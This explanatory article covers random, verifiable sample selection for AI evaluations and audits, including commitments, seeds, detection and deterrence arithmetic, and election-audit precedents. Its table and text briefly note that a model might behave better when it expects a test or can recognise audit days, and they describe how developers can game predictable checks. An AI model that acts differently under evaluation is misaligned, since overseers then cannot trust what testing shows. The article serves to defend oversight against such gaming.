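# Unpredictable and verifiable random selection in AI evaluations and audits

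## What a fair random selection must guarantee

Random selection in AI evaluation means using chance to decide which questions a model must answer, which records an inspector opens, or which company an auditor examines. Evaluators, who test or audit AI systems, can rarely check everything, so they check a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. Those conclusions are sound only if nobody with a stake in the result knew the sample in advance or influenced its selection. Outsiders who rely on the result also need a way to confirm this themselves, and most methods for doing so come from cryptography.

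A check fails when the inspected party can guess it, as Meta's handling of scam advertisements in Japan shows. In 2024 Japanese regulators were unhappy about the many scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta, which owns both, feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described the company's response on 31 December 2025, using internal Meta documents, in an article reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta's staff had noticed that the regulators searched the Ad Library, the company's public database of its ads, as a "simple test" of how well it dealt with scams. The staff listed the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users most often typed there to find fraudulent ads, then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted whatever looked fraudulent. Within a few months they were finding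 fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and they found none in the last four days of the campaign. Japan did not impose verification. Meta later used the method in other countries, with keyword lists "meant to mimic what regulators may search for", according to the copy of the article in Carrier Management (2025).

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that this was not misleading, because the deleted ads disappeared from the platforms as well as from the library. Even if so, the regulators' test would have lost its value. Suppose that 10,000 scam ads are running in a country and that searches for the predictable keywords find 200 of them. Deleting those 200 would reduce the regulators' count to zero while 98 per cent of the scam ads kept running.

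Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, use the case to show what happens when the audited party can observe the auditor's queries. They say Meta monitored the regulators' keywords, but the Reuters article describes only searches by Japanese users in general. That is arguably worse for evaluators, because it means Meta needed only a good guess at the regulators' keywords. Drawing keywords at random from a large vocabulary would have made them much harder to guess. But Meta also had its systems rerun their enforcement checks on every ad that a new library search returned. Random keywords would not have prevented this, because the search itself triggered the clean-up.

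### Outside evaluation in late 2026

Evaluators have mostly tested frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, through external interfaces before release, according to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. A US government centre has carried out more than 40 evaluations since 2024, according to The Next Web, at first under agreements with only two companies and now also with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

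On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the right to publish and access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged the same that day, according to Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). By the end of the month, six companies had signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

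AI labs have been uneven in putting independent oversight into practice. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that in October the company began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for a pilot in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the pilot falls far short of what Altman promised. The labs have also agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that an Illinois statute will require independent compliance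 audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but only from January 2028.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what information embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. His remedy is access to people. But an auditor who does receive a million documents has to choose which to read, and a developer (the organisation whose system is under evaluation) that can predict or influence the choice has disclosed very little. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that reviewing randomly sampled AI interactions does not let anyone anticipate new problems. He is right, and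 this is the limit of the method, because a random sample measures only what is already in the collection, which does not include failures that have not happened yet.

### What gets selected, and who gains

In the table, the "holder" is the party that keeps the private data being sampled. The holder may be the developer, as with internal logs, or the maintainer of a benchmark (a standard set of test questions).

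| Object of the choice | Who gains by predicting it | Who gains by steering it |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions put to a model | The developer, who can train on those questions or patch the answers; a model that behaves better when it expects a test | A developer who wants easy questions; an evaluator who wants a striking failure or a clean result |
| Questions disclosed from a private test set | The holder, who can correct the questions that outsiders will see and leave the faulty ones | The holder, who can display its best questions as typical |
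| Logs of training or deployment | The developer, who can edit or drop the chosen entries in time | The developer, away from an incident; the evaluator, towards one or away from it |
| Computing jobs | The developer, who can hide an undeclared training run among jobs that nobody will inspect | The developer, for the same reason |
| Audit dates | The developer, who can suspend a practice for the day; a model that can tell audit days from others | The developer, towards a quiet week; the evaluator, towards a convenient one |
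| Audited companies | Any company that learns it is safe this year and relaxes | A company that wants the audit to fall on a rival; an evaluator with favourites |

The developer is the obvious suspect in most rows, but a fair procedure must guard against other parties too. The model can matter separately, since frontier models behave somewhat differently depending on who the user appears to be. An evaluator may also want a finding that builds its reputation, or may want to keep a client. For this reason, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, rules out any payment that depends on the findings. If the evaluator and developer both prefer a clean result, neither has a reason to expose the other, and the only remaining safeguard is the outside verifier, meaning anyone who later checks that the selection took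 place as promised.

### Four properties

Suppose an evaluator will inspect 100 logs from a pool of 10,000, where the pool is a complete and fixed list. In a step called the draw, a published rule turns a random value, the seed, into the numbers of the 100 logs. Four properties make the result acceptable to parties who don't trust each other.

A selection is *unpredictable before a stated time* if no party can guess what the sample will contain with better odds than those published, even using everything it knows before that time and any feasible amount of computing. Here each log has a 1 per cent chance of inspection, so the selection would be predictable if a developer could work out beforehand that some log's chance was really 3 per cent, or zero. The definition includes a time because the sample must stay unpredictable until nobody can act on a prediction. If the seed becomes known on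 Monday but the holder of the logs can edit them until Tuesday, the holder can work out which logs will be inspected and change them. Sometimes one party, such as an evaluator, is allowed to know the sample early, and the definition must then list that party as an exception.

*Resistance to bias* limits how far any party can influence the selection, whereas unpredictability limits what a party can know about it beforehand. For any feature a sample might have, such as missing every log of a certain incident, the probability that the accepted sample has it must stay within a stated small margin of its probability in an honest draw. This must hold whatever a party does, including stalling, walking out or starting again. Suppose that one honest draw in ten would produce a sample the holder likes, and that the holder can secretly discard draws and repeat them. With ten attempts, its chance of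 getting a sample it likes rises from 10 per cent to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Cryptographers call this grinding, and it biases the outcome even though the holder cannot predict any single draw. Conversely, a selection can be unbiased but predictable, as it would be if it reused last week's published lottery numbers.

A fair selection must also have a *unique valid outcome*, meaning that exactly one sample is correct for a given pool, rule and occasion. An ambiguous rule lets whoever applies it choose among several samples, just as repeated draws would. Suppose a rule takes its seed from "the value published on Tuesday" by a service that publishes one every minute, or 1,440 a day. A kind of sample that turns up once in a hundred honest draws is almost certain to appear among the 1,440 possible samples, and whoever applies the rule can pick it and truthfully claim to have followed the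 instructions.

*Public verifiability* means that anyone can use only public records to run a check that accepts the valid sample and rejects every other, without trusting the parties or needing their help. The logs themselves can stay private, because their numbers in the list are enough to show which ones the rule picked. Recomputing the draw confirms that the sample follows from the seed, but not that nobody knew the seed in advance. For that, the verifier has to rely on assumptions about where the seed came from.

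Secrecy, randomness and verifiability are different properties, though people often treat them as if each implied the others. An evaluator who picks the 100 logs that look most damning and locks the list in a drawer has made a secret selection but not a random one, so the failure rate in those logs can't be used to estimate the rate in the whole pool. If the selection rule takes its numbers from the first page of a printed table of random digits, the numbers are random, but a developer who knows the rule can buy the same book and work out which logs will be picked. If the rule is to inspect every hundredth log, starting with the first, anyone can verify that it was followed, but anyone can also predict which logs will be inspected.

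An evaluator could toss a coin for each of ten logs and inspect those that come up heads. The selection would be random and the developer could not predict it, but the evaluator could not prove this to outsiders. Every sequence of ten tosses has the same probability, 1 in 1,024, so outsiders could not tell the real sequence from one the evaluator made up to include the logs it wanted. Filming the tosses is only a partial remedy, since the evaluator could film twenty rounds and publish the one it prefers.

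### Hashes, commitments, signatures and seeds

Four standard tools from cryptography do most of the work of turning such private procedures into checkable ones.

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one character of the file gives an unrelated string. Different files with the same hash must exist, because there are more files than strings, but for a sound hash function nobody can feasibly find two. A holder that publishes the hash of its list of logs therefore can't change the list undetected, because anyone who later receives the file can hash it and compare the result with the published hash.

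A plain hash is a poor way to hide a message that has few possible values. Suppose an evaluator has chosen an audit date and wants to keep it secret for now, but also wants to be able to prove later that it did not change the date. If it publishes the hash of "14 March 2027", the developer can hash all 365 dates of the year and find the match in an instant. A *salted hash commitment* prevents this. The evaluator generates a long random string r, called the salt, and publishes c = H(r ‖ m), where m is the message, H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". On the day of the audit it reveals r and m, and anyone can recompute c. The commitment is *binding* because, to claim a different date, the evaluator would need another salt and date with the same hash, which it cannot feasibly find. It is also *hiding* because the developer cannot test a guess at the date without also guessing the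 salt, and a 256-bit salt has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. Hiding needs a slightly stronger assumption than binding does, namely that the hash looks random to anyone who lacks the salt.

In an audit, a commitment does not prevent the evaluator from choosing a date for its own convenience, or force it to open the commitment later. An evaluator could publish commitments to twelve different dates and open whichever one suits it, so the rule must state how many commitments count and what happens if one is never opened.

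A *digital signature* ties a statement to whoever made it. The signer uses a private key to produce a signature for one particular message, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check it. Forging the signature without the private key is infeasible. A holder that signs its commitment to the pool cannot later deny having made it. If it signs two different pools for the same audit, the two signatures prove that it did so. A signature does not reliably show when it was made, and it does not show that the signed statement is true.

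The last tool is the *pseudorandom expansion of a seed*. Drawing 100 logs takes many random numbers, so the parties agree on a single seed s and compute the numbers from it, for example as H(s ‖ 1), H(s ‖ 2), H(s ‖ 3) and so on. These values look like independent random strings to anyone who does not know s, but anyone who knows s can reproduce them exactly in milliseconds, so outside verifiers can check them. Expansion adds no randomness. With a two-digit seed, only 100 different samples are possible. A developer can compute all of them before the draw, and roughly 3,700 of the 10,000 logs will appear in none of them.

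In a log inspection, the holder numbers its list and publishes a signed, salted commitment to it, and the evaluator publishes the rule. Only after that does a seed appear, and everyone computes the same 100 numbers from it. A holder that knew the seed before committing could reshuffle its list until the incriminating logs fell outside the sample. The seed therefore has to come after the commitment, from a source that no party with an interest in the sample can control. None of these tools can supply it.

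## How much a random sample can detect

Suppose that k of the n logs in a pool are bad, meaning that an evaluator who read one would find a violation in it. A fair draw picks m logs. There are C(n, m) ways to choose m logs from n, all equally likely, and C(n − k, m) of them contain only good logs. The chance that the sample contains at least one bad log is therefore

P = 1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m).

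A random sample is much more likely to detect a widespread violation than an isolated one. If one log in a pool of 1,000 is bad, a sample of 100 has a 10% chance of including it. If ten are bad, the chance of missing all of them is 900/1,000 × 899/999 × … × 891/991, or about 35%, so the chance of including at least one is about 65%. With fifty bad logs, that chance exceeds 99%.

An evaluator can instead decide on each log separately, selecting it with probability p. Each bad log then escapes with probability 1 − p, and

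P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Selecting each log independently with probability p suits logs that arrive one at a time, but the sample size varies. With p = 0.10 and 1,000 logs, it usually falls between 80 and 120.

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) calculates the first three rows of this table for a protocol that lets a data holder disclose a provably random sample. The last row follows from the second formula.

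| Pool | Selection | 1 bad item | 5 bad | 10 bad | 50 bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | exactly 10 | 0.100 | 0.416 | 0.670 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | exactly 100 | 0.100 | 0.410 | 0.653 | 0.996 |
| 10,000 | exactly 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.410 | 0.651 | 0.995 |
| any size | each item with p = 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.410 | 0.651 | 0.995 |

The two formulas diverge when the sample is tiny and much of the pool is bad. Karamuk and colleagues consider 100 items, half of them bad, inspected at a rate of 1 per cent. Drawing exactly one item finds a bad one with probability 0.50. Selecting each item independently with a 1 per cent chance lowers that probability to 0.395, largely because this method selects nothing 37 per cent of the time.

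At a fixed inspection rate, the chance of detection depends mainly on the number of bad items, so a cheat will keep that number small. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws this conclusion for AFTUNE, a system that lets customers of a cloud fine-tuning service check the training computation by rerunning randomly chosen blocks of it. A cheating provider's best strategy is to confine its tampering to as few blocks as possible. Customers can respond by insisting on smaller blocks, so that the same tampering affects more of them. If the provider replaces every layer of a model at one training step and the customer checks 20 per cent of the blocks, the calculated chance of detection is 87.3 per cent with four layers to a block and 98.0 per cent with two.

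The formulas hold even when bad items are clustered, as long as the evaluator picks items individually. A sample of individually drawn logs is equally likely to include at least one of ten bad logs whether the ten came from one afternoon or from ten different months. If the evaluator instead picked whole days at a 10 per cent rate, it would have only a 10 per cent chance of including that afternoon.

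### Planning the sample size

An evaluator rarely knows k, so it can choose q, the smallest share of bad items it wants to be reasonably sure of detecting. In a large pool, each selected item is good with probability 1 − q, so a sample of m items misses every bad one with probability (1 − q)ᵐ. To keep this probability at or below 5 per cent, the evaluator needs m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q), which is 299 items if 1 per cent are bad and 2,995 if 0.1 per cent are. The minimum is approximately 3/q, because ln 0.05 is close to −3.

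| Share of bad items | 50% detection | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For a given share of bad items, the size of the pool has little effect on the sample size needed to detect them. If 1 per cent of items are bad, a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one bad item requires a random sample of 294 from a pool of 10,000, or 258 from a pool of 1,000.

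*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to calculate how many oral audits a lab needs when its staff must explain AI-written work without help from AI. If staff would fail on 25 per cent of the lab's projects, 17 random audits per quarter give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. At a 5 per cent failure rate, the lab would need 90 audits per quarter for the same chance.

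If 1 per cent or more of a pool is bad, a random sample of 299 items has at most a 5 per cent chance of containing no bad items. The chance of passing such a pool stays within that limit only if the evaluator fixes the sample size in advance. Suppose the evaluator finds one bad item among the 299 and extends the sample to 473, the correct size for a plan that tolerates one bad item. Either plan alone would pass a pool with 1 per cent bad items about 5 per cent of the time. An evaluator that uses both plans this way passes such a pool about 7.6 per cent of the time, and further extensions add to that.

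*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for bounding the probability that the next session will show a kind of failure not yet seen. A developer using it can look at the results after every test and stop at any time. In an experiment on real coding-agent sessions, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify, at 95 per cent confidence, that this probability was below 10 per cent.

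In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) asked how common a new type of misbehaviour could be in ChatGPT traffic without their audit finding it. They assumed that the audit would notice any type that appeared at least ten times in the sample, allowed for up to ten new types, and capped the total chance of missing one at 5 per cent. With about 700,000 conversations, the lowest rate they could reliably detect was 0.00286 per cent, or about 20 expected occurrences. A 95 per cent chance of seeing one type at least once requires only three expected occurrences, so these more realistic requirements raise the lowest detectable rate almost sevenfold.

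### Estimating a failure rate

Finding one failure proves that failures exist but gives little idea of how many there are. An evaluator can estimate the failure rate in the pool from the rate in a random sample of m items. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that the two rates differ by ε or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2mε²). Setting this bound to 5 per cent with ε = 0.05 gives m = ln 40 / (2 × 0.05²), so an estimate within 5 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence takes about 738 items. An estimate within 1 point at the same confidence takes about 18,445.

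A margin of error of five percentage points may be good enough for a failure rate near 30 per cent, but not for one near 1 per cent. Rare failures call for an error that is small relative to the failure rate, and that takes many runs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million runs. A 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one such failure takes about 300,000 runs.

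### Looking harder where failures are likely

Uniform sampling wastes effort when the evaluator already has some idea of where the failures are. *Stratified sampling* divides the pool into groups and draws a sample from each, while *risk-weighted sampling* gives suspicious items a higher chance of selection. Financial auditors also stratify. Under *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, the US board that oversees company auditors, they examine every item that is too important to leave to chance and sample only from the rest.

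Suppose 100 of the 1,000 logs come from AI agents with access to sensitive systems, and the evaluator draws 50 logs from these and 50 from the 900 routine ones. If all ten bad logs are in the sensitive group, the chance of detection rises from 65 to 99.9 per cent, although the evaluator still reads only 100 logs. If all ten are routine, the chance falls to 44 per cent.

The evaluator can still estimate the overall failure rate by counting each bad log it finds as one divided by that log's chance of selection. A bad log from the sensitive group counts as two, because the evaluator read half of that group, and one from the routine group counts as 18. This works only if the evaluator knows these chances and every log that could be bad has some chance of being selected. If some chances are very small, a single bad log could count as thousands, and the estimate would vary widely from sample to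 sample.

The ideal weights would put all the sampling on bad items. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) points out that nobody can know those weights before inspecting the items. But failures tend to cluster. On one family of school arithmetic problems, Kim and colleagues found that about 82 per cent of a small OpenAI model's failures occurred when the problem contained the fraction 2/7. By learning where each model failed and sampling more heavily there, they needed up to 156 times fewer runs than with uniform sampling. They kept some uniform sampling so that no part of the pool had a negligible chance of being selected.

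*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) weights a model's answers instead of the questions it is asked. The method alters a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, samples from the copy, and corrects for the alteration. This matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it needs access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack. It is also easy to read too much into a clean result from targeted testing. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) warns that people may mistake passing a particular set of audits for general robustness.

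These gains depend on the failures staying where they are. In the example, a developer that knows the weights would move its violations into the routine logs, where each has a 5.6 per cent chance of inspection instead of the 10 per cent it would have under uniform sampling. Because the evaluator can read only a tenth of the logs, any weighting that raises the chance for some logs must lower it below 10 per cent for others. Uniform sampling is therefore the safest choice if the developer can freely place a violation in any log.

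Weighting the sample helps when the failures are hard to move. Poisoned training data, for instance, has to enter through the input. For one such attack, Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 10 per cent of the input blocks gives a 97.8 per cent chance of detection, compared with 35.9 per cent for checking 20 per cent of all blocks. They advise the customer to wait until training has finished before checking, because a provider that can watch the checks may learn their pattern and shift its tampering elsewhere. Bodkin and colleagues would choose some audits by risk and others at random or by stratified sampling. They want the random portion for tracking trends, but it also means that any project could be inspected.

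### When a small sample deters

Even a 10 per cent chance of detection can deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. Let G be what a developer gains from undetected cheating, R what it loses if the evaluator catches it, and p the probability that this happens. Cheating brings (1 − p)G − pR on average, and honesty brings zero. Honesty is at least as good when (1 − p)G ≤ pR, which rearranges to

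p ≥ G / (G + R).

Karamuk and colleagues calculate that the loss R must be nine times the gain at p = 0.10 and nineteen times at p = 0.05. R is a net loss, so if the developer keeps its gain even when caught, the penalty at p = 0.10 must be ten times the gain. Larger schemes are easier to deter. Ten violations among the 1,000 logs may bring ten times the gain of one, but they also raise p to 0.65, so a loss of 5.3 times the gain from a single violation is enough. These figures assume that the developer gets only one draw, because hidden repeat attempts would lower p drastically.

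The formula assumes that the developer is risk-neutral, caring only about the average outcome. A cautious company needs less deterrence than the formula implies. A company that is running out of money, or believes it must win a race to survive, may need more. The penalty is also limited by what the company has to lose. If the most it can lose is five times the gain, p must be at least one in six.

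A shakier assumption is that the evaluator will recognise a violation once it is selected. The PCAOB standard notes that an auditor can examine every item and still miss a misstatement. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) calculates the chance that an audit exposes a fault by multiplying factors that include the probability of catching it and the probability of reporting it. The paper assumes, without measuring, that internal auditors report only 60 per cent of what they catch, but the multiplication is sound. If the draw selects 10 per cent of logs and the reviewer recognises half of the violations in them and reports 60 per cent of those, p is 0.03 and the loss must be about 32 times the gain.

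When an evaluator questions a model live, finding a problem also depends on luck, because even the right question may not reveal it if asked only once. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. When they took one answer to each, 1.6 per cent of the requests produced a harmful answer, but when they took 10,000 answers to each, 74 per cent produced at least one.

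Reviewers can also wrongly condemn an honest developer. If they do so with probability f, an honest developer loses fR on average, and the condition becomes (1 − p)G ≤ (p − f)R. With p = 0.10 and f = 0.05, the loss must be at least 18 times the gain. A developer might also claim that a selected log is missing, so Karamuk and colleagues advise counting any selected item that the holder doesn't produce as a failure.

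The threat of punishment must also be credible. Jin and colleagues argue that a single detection permanently destroys trust, but a customer with no comparable provider may stay anyway. If two out of three developers caught cheating go unpunished and keep their gains, a 10 per cent detection rate deters cheating only when the loss from punishment is at least 29 times the gain from cheating. Bodkin and colleagues would fix the consequences in advance, so that a lab that failed an audit could not release any system that depended on the audited work until staff had shown that they understood it. However, the lab's own leadership would enforce this rule, while the auditors monitored compliance.

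### Rare disasters and missing records

Penalties can discourage cheating, but some of the worst failures may be accidents, and the evaluator has to find those. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations and does $1 billion of damage costs as much per conversation, on average, as one that happens once in 100 and does $10,000 of damage. A random sample of 299 conversations has a 95 per cent chance of including the more common failure and a 0.003 per cent chance of including the rarer one. A 95 per cent chance of including the rarer one would require a sample of about 30 million conversations.

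Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting for it afterwards. They acknowledge that this may not be enough if the failure comes from a new ability that old conversations do not bring out. More generally, Li and colleagues state that if harm has no upper bound, no sample can bound the expected harm from unseen failures, because an event too rare to detect could still do enough harm to dominate the total.

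Sampling also cannot establish that the pool is complete. A log that the developer leaves off the list cannot be selected, however large the sample. Financial auditors face the same problem, since sampling recorded sales never reveals unrecorded ones. Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor looking for shipments that the company never recorded as sales should sample from a source that would include them, such as shipping documents. An AI evaluator could similarly sample jobs from a data centre's billing records and ask for the log of each. This would expose omitted logs as long as the developer did not also control the billing records.

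## From published rule to selected sample

These probabilities assume a fair draw, which depends mostly on doing a few simple things in the right order. *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, a project of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a generic procedure. The organiser publishes a statement S, which explains exactly how the draw will work and specifies a random value R that does not exist yet. Once R appears, anyone can compute the seed Z = Hash(S ‖ R), and all the random numbers in the draw are derived from Z. R may come from a randomness beacon, which is a public service that publishes fresh random values on a schedule, or from a lottery or a roll of dice.

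For a private set of test questions, the steps are as follows:

1. The holder numbers the questions and publishes a commitment to the list.
2. The evaluator publishes S, which contains that commitment, the number of questions to draw, the selection algorithm, the source and exact time of R, and the treatment of any question that turns out to be unavailable.
3. Everyone waits for R.
4. Anyone can now compute Z, expand it into a stream of random-looking numbers and run the algorithm.
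5. The evaluator publishes R and the numbers of the selected questions, and outside verifiers have a fixed period in which to repeat the calculation and object.

Only R is random in this procedure. NIST calls this a duality, because the goal is randomness but the public can check the selection only if everything done with the random value is deterministic.

Hashing S together with R also gives different audits unrelated samples. If two evaluators each drew from 1,000 items using the same algorithm and used R alone as the seed, they would select the same item numbers. Including S in the hash prevents this, and changing even a comma in S produces an unrelated sample.

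### Why the order matters

This sensitivity to wording helps honest parties only if S was public before R. Someone who already knows R can reword S until it gives the sample they want, and a computer can try hundreds of versions in well under a second.

The holder must also commit to the pool before R is generated. Calandrino, Halderman and Felten (2008) argue in *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection* that election officials should generate the seed only after committing irrevocably to all results, because a cheat who knew the sample could falsify the tallies that nobody was going to recount. Similarly, a developer reporting its own benchmark scores could falsify the answers it knew nobody would check. S includes the commitment because otherwise the holder could commit to several versions of the pool and, once R was out, claim that S referred to the most convenient one.

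R should also come long enough after S that others can confirm S came first. Delaying the last step is also a problem, because an evaluator that computes the sample privately and publishes it only if it likes the result can draw as many times as it wants.

### Drawing 5 items out of 1,000

Computers produce random numbers in ranges whose sizes are powers of two, but pool sizes seldom are. Suppose an algorithm must choose one of ten items using a single random byte, which has 256 possible values from 0 to 255. If it divides the byte by ten and uses the remainder, the remainders 0 to 5 each come from 26 values and the remainders 6 to 9 each come from 25, because 256 is 25 × 10 + 6. Each of the first six items therefore has a 26/256 chance (10.16 per cent) of being chosen, and each of the last four has a 25/256 chance (9.77 per cent). This difference is called *modulo bias*. *Rejection sampling*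 removes it by discarding the values 250 to 255 and taking the next byte instead, which leaves 25 values for each item.

To draw several different items, an evaluator can use a *Fisher–Yates shuffle*, which repeatedly picks one of the items not yet chosen. Suppose the evaluator needs five of 1,000 test items, which start in positions 1 to 1,000. It first picks any position and swaps the item there with the one in position 1. It then picks from positions 2 to 1,000 and swaps that item with the one in position 2, and so on. It can stop after five picks, and the items in the first five positions are the sample.

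Suppose that expanding Z gives a stream of 16-bit numbers, each between 0 and 65,535, that begins 41,336, 65,210, 8,327, 23,517, 50,902, 3,804 (invented for illustration). With 1,000 positions open, the algorithm accepts only numbers below 65,000, the largest multiple of 1,000 in that range. The limit changes slightly at each pick.

| Pick | Open positions | Number | Accept if below | Remainder | Position chosen | Item selected |
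|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1,000 | 41,336 | 65,000 | 336 | 337 | 337 |
| 2 | 2 to 1,000 | 65,210 | 64,935 | rejected | – | – |
| 2, again | 2 to 1,000 | 8,327 | 64,935 | 335 | 337 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 to 1,000 | 23,517 | 64,870 | 563 | 566 | 566 |
| 4 | 4 to 1,000 | 50,902 | 64,805 | 55 | 59 | 59 |
| 5 | 5 to 1,000 | 3,804 | 64,740 | 816 | 821 | 821 |

The second pick is position 337 again. The first pick swapped items 1 and 337, so position 337 now holds item 1, and the algorithm selects that. These swaps prevent any item from being selected twice. If the stream is uniform, each of the roughly 8.25 trillion possible sets of five is equally likely.

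Skipping the rejection step would have turned 65,210 into item 277 and moved every later number to the next pick. The resulting sample would be almost entirely different, though almost as fair, so S has to specify the method. Rejection matters less when the random numbers are very large. With 128-bit numbers and a pool of 25, the favoured items' chances of selection rise by less than one part in 10³⁷.

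S must do more than name a programming language's built-in shuffle, because libraries change. *Randompack* (2026), which describes a library meant to give the same random numbers on every platform, reports that NumPy, Rust, Go and others adopted a faster rejection method from 2019 onwards. The same seed may therefore give different samples before and after such a change. Small errors can also distort the sample. As printed, *Randompack*'s description of Floyd's method, another way to draw a sample, numbers the items from 0 but draws from 1 upwards, so item 0 could never be selected from a pool larger than the sample. *Verifying the Fisher-Yates Shuffle Algorithm in Dafny* (2025) shows how to exclude such errors with a machine-checked proof that an implementation shuffles correctly. The proof assumes a uniform source of random numbers, so it doesn't protect against a bad seed.

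### Lotteries, dice and visas

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, draws ten volunteers each year for the committee that nominates its leaders. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (RFC 3797; Eastlake, 2004) describes how to make this draw so that anyone can verify that it was fair. The administrator publishes a numbered list of volunteers and specifies which future public numbers will be used, such as the winning numbers of a particular government lottery. The hash of those numbers then determines the order in which the algorithm picks people from the list.

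Eastlake accepts stock-market volumes or horse-racing results in principle, but he prefers lotteries because he has found that trading suspensions, mergers and changes in rounding leave people unsure which stock-market figure to use. He recommends using only three or four sources, since each extra one can be late or cancelled. He also wants the last one to become available to supply much of the randomness. Otherwise, someone with slight influence over it could work out the effect of each possible value and push for a favourable one.

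Election auditors have used dice to select samples. In the United States, Cordero (2006) found in *Election Audits* that none of the states requiring audits specified how to make the random selection, and that some counties used software the public could not oversee. With David Wagner and David Dill, he proposed rolling ten-sided dice, one for each digit. As Calandrino and colleagues describe the method, officials choosing from 5,000 precincts roll again if they get a number that matches no precinct, such as 6,449, which is rejection sampling by hand. But officials need a new roll for every precinct they select. Calandrino and colleagues also object that watching a roll doesn't verify it, because a skilled cheat can swap dice or make one side sticky in plain sight. They would have several people roll dice privately, bring the results in sealed envelopes and combine them into one seed. The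 sample is then unpredictable if at least one participant is honest.

*A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) describes a method that also uses dice or a similar physical source only for the seed. A risk-limiting audit compares a reported election result with randomly chosen paper ballots until the evidence is strong enough or officials have counted every ballot by hand. Beforehand, officials compile a manifest, which lists how many ballots each batch contains. If the first batch holds 230 ballots and the random number is 254, they fetch the 24th ballot in the second batch. In Merced County, California, in 2011, four people each contributed two digits to a seed, and a public SHA-256 generator used that seed to compute 198 numbers between 1 and 7,120.

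Using a computer to list all 100 million samples that Merced's eight-digit seed allowed would hardly have helped an attacker. Each ballot would appear in about 2.7 million of them, and even the ballot that appeared least often would have about 99.8 per cent of its fair chance of selection. Rescorla (2009), in *On the Security of Election Audits with Low Entropy Randomness*, likewise found that cryptographic generators appear safe with modest seeds. Printed tables of random numbers did worse in his simulations, because an attacker who knows the table can target precincts that appear in it less often than average. With 10 of 1,000 precincts corrupted and a table of 200,000 entries, a 95 per cent chance of detection required auditing 340 precincts, compared with 258 under truly random selection.

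Pennsylvania officials catalogued the ballot batches and then rolled 20 ten-sided dice on a live webcast, according to Votebeat (2022). California's Orange County publishes its 20-digit seed and the name of the sampling program on a web page, *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed*, so that observers can reproduce the sample.

Joshua Kroll and colleagues applied similar ideas to automated decisions in *Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 law-review article that Karamuk and colleagues count among the forerunners of their own sampling protocol. Its main example is the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which allocates 50,000 residence visas a year. The lottery software apparently took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could reproduce a draw, even with the published code. The article proposes that the State Department commit to its software and the applications, obtain a seed it cannot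 control, and publish a *zero-knowledge proof* that the committed software, run on the committed applications, produces the announced winners. Such a proof lets anyone verify that a statement is true without learning anything else.

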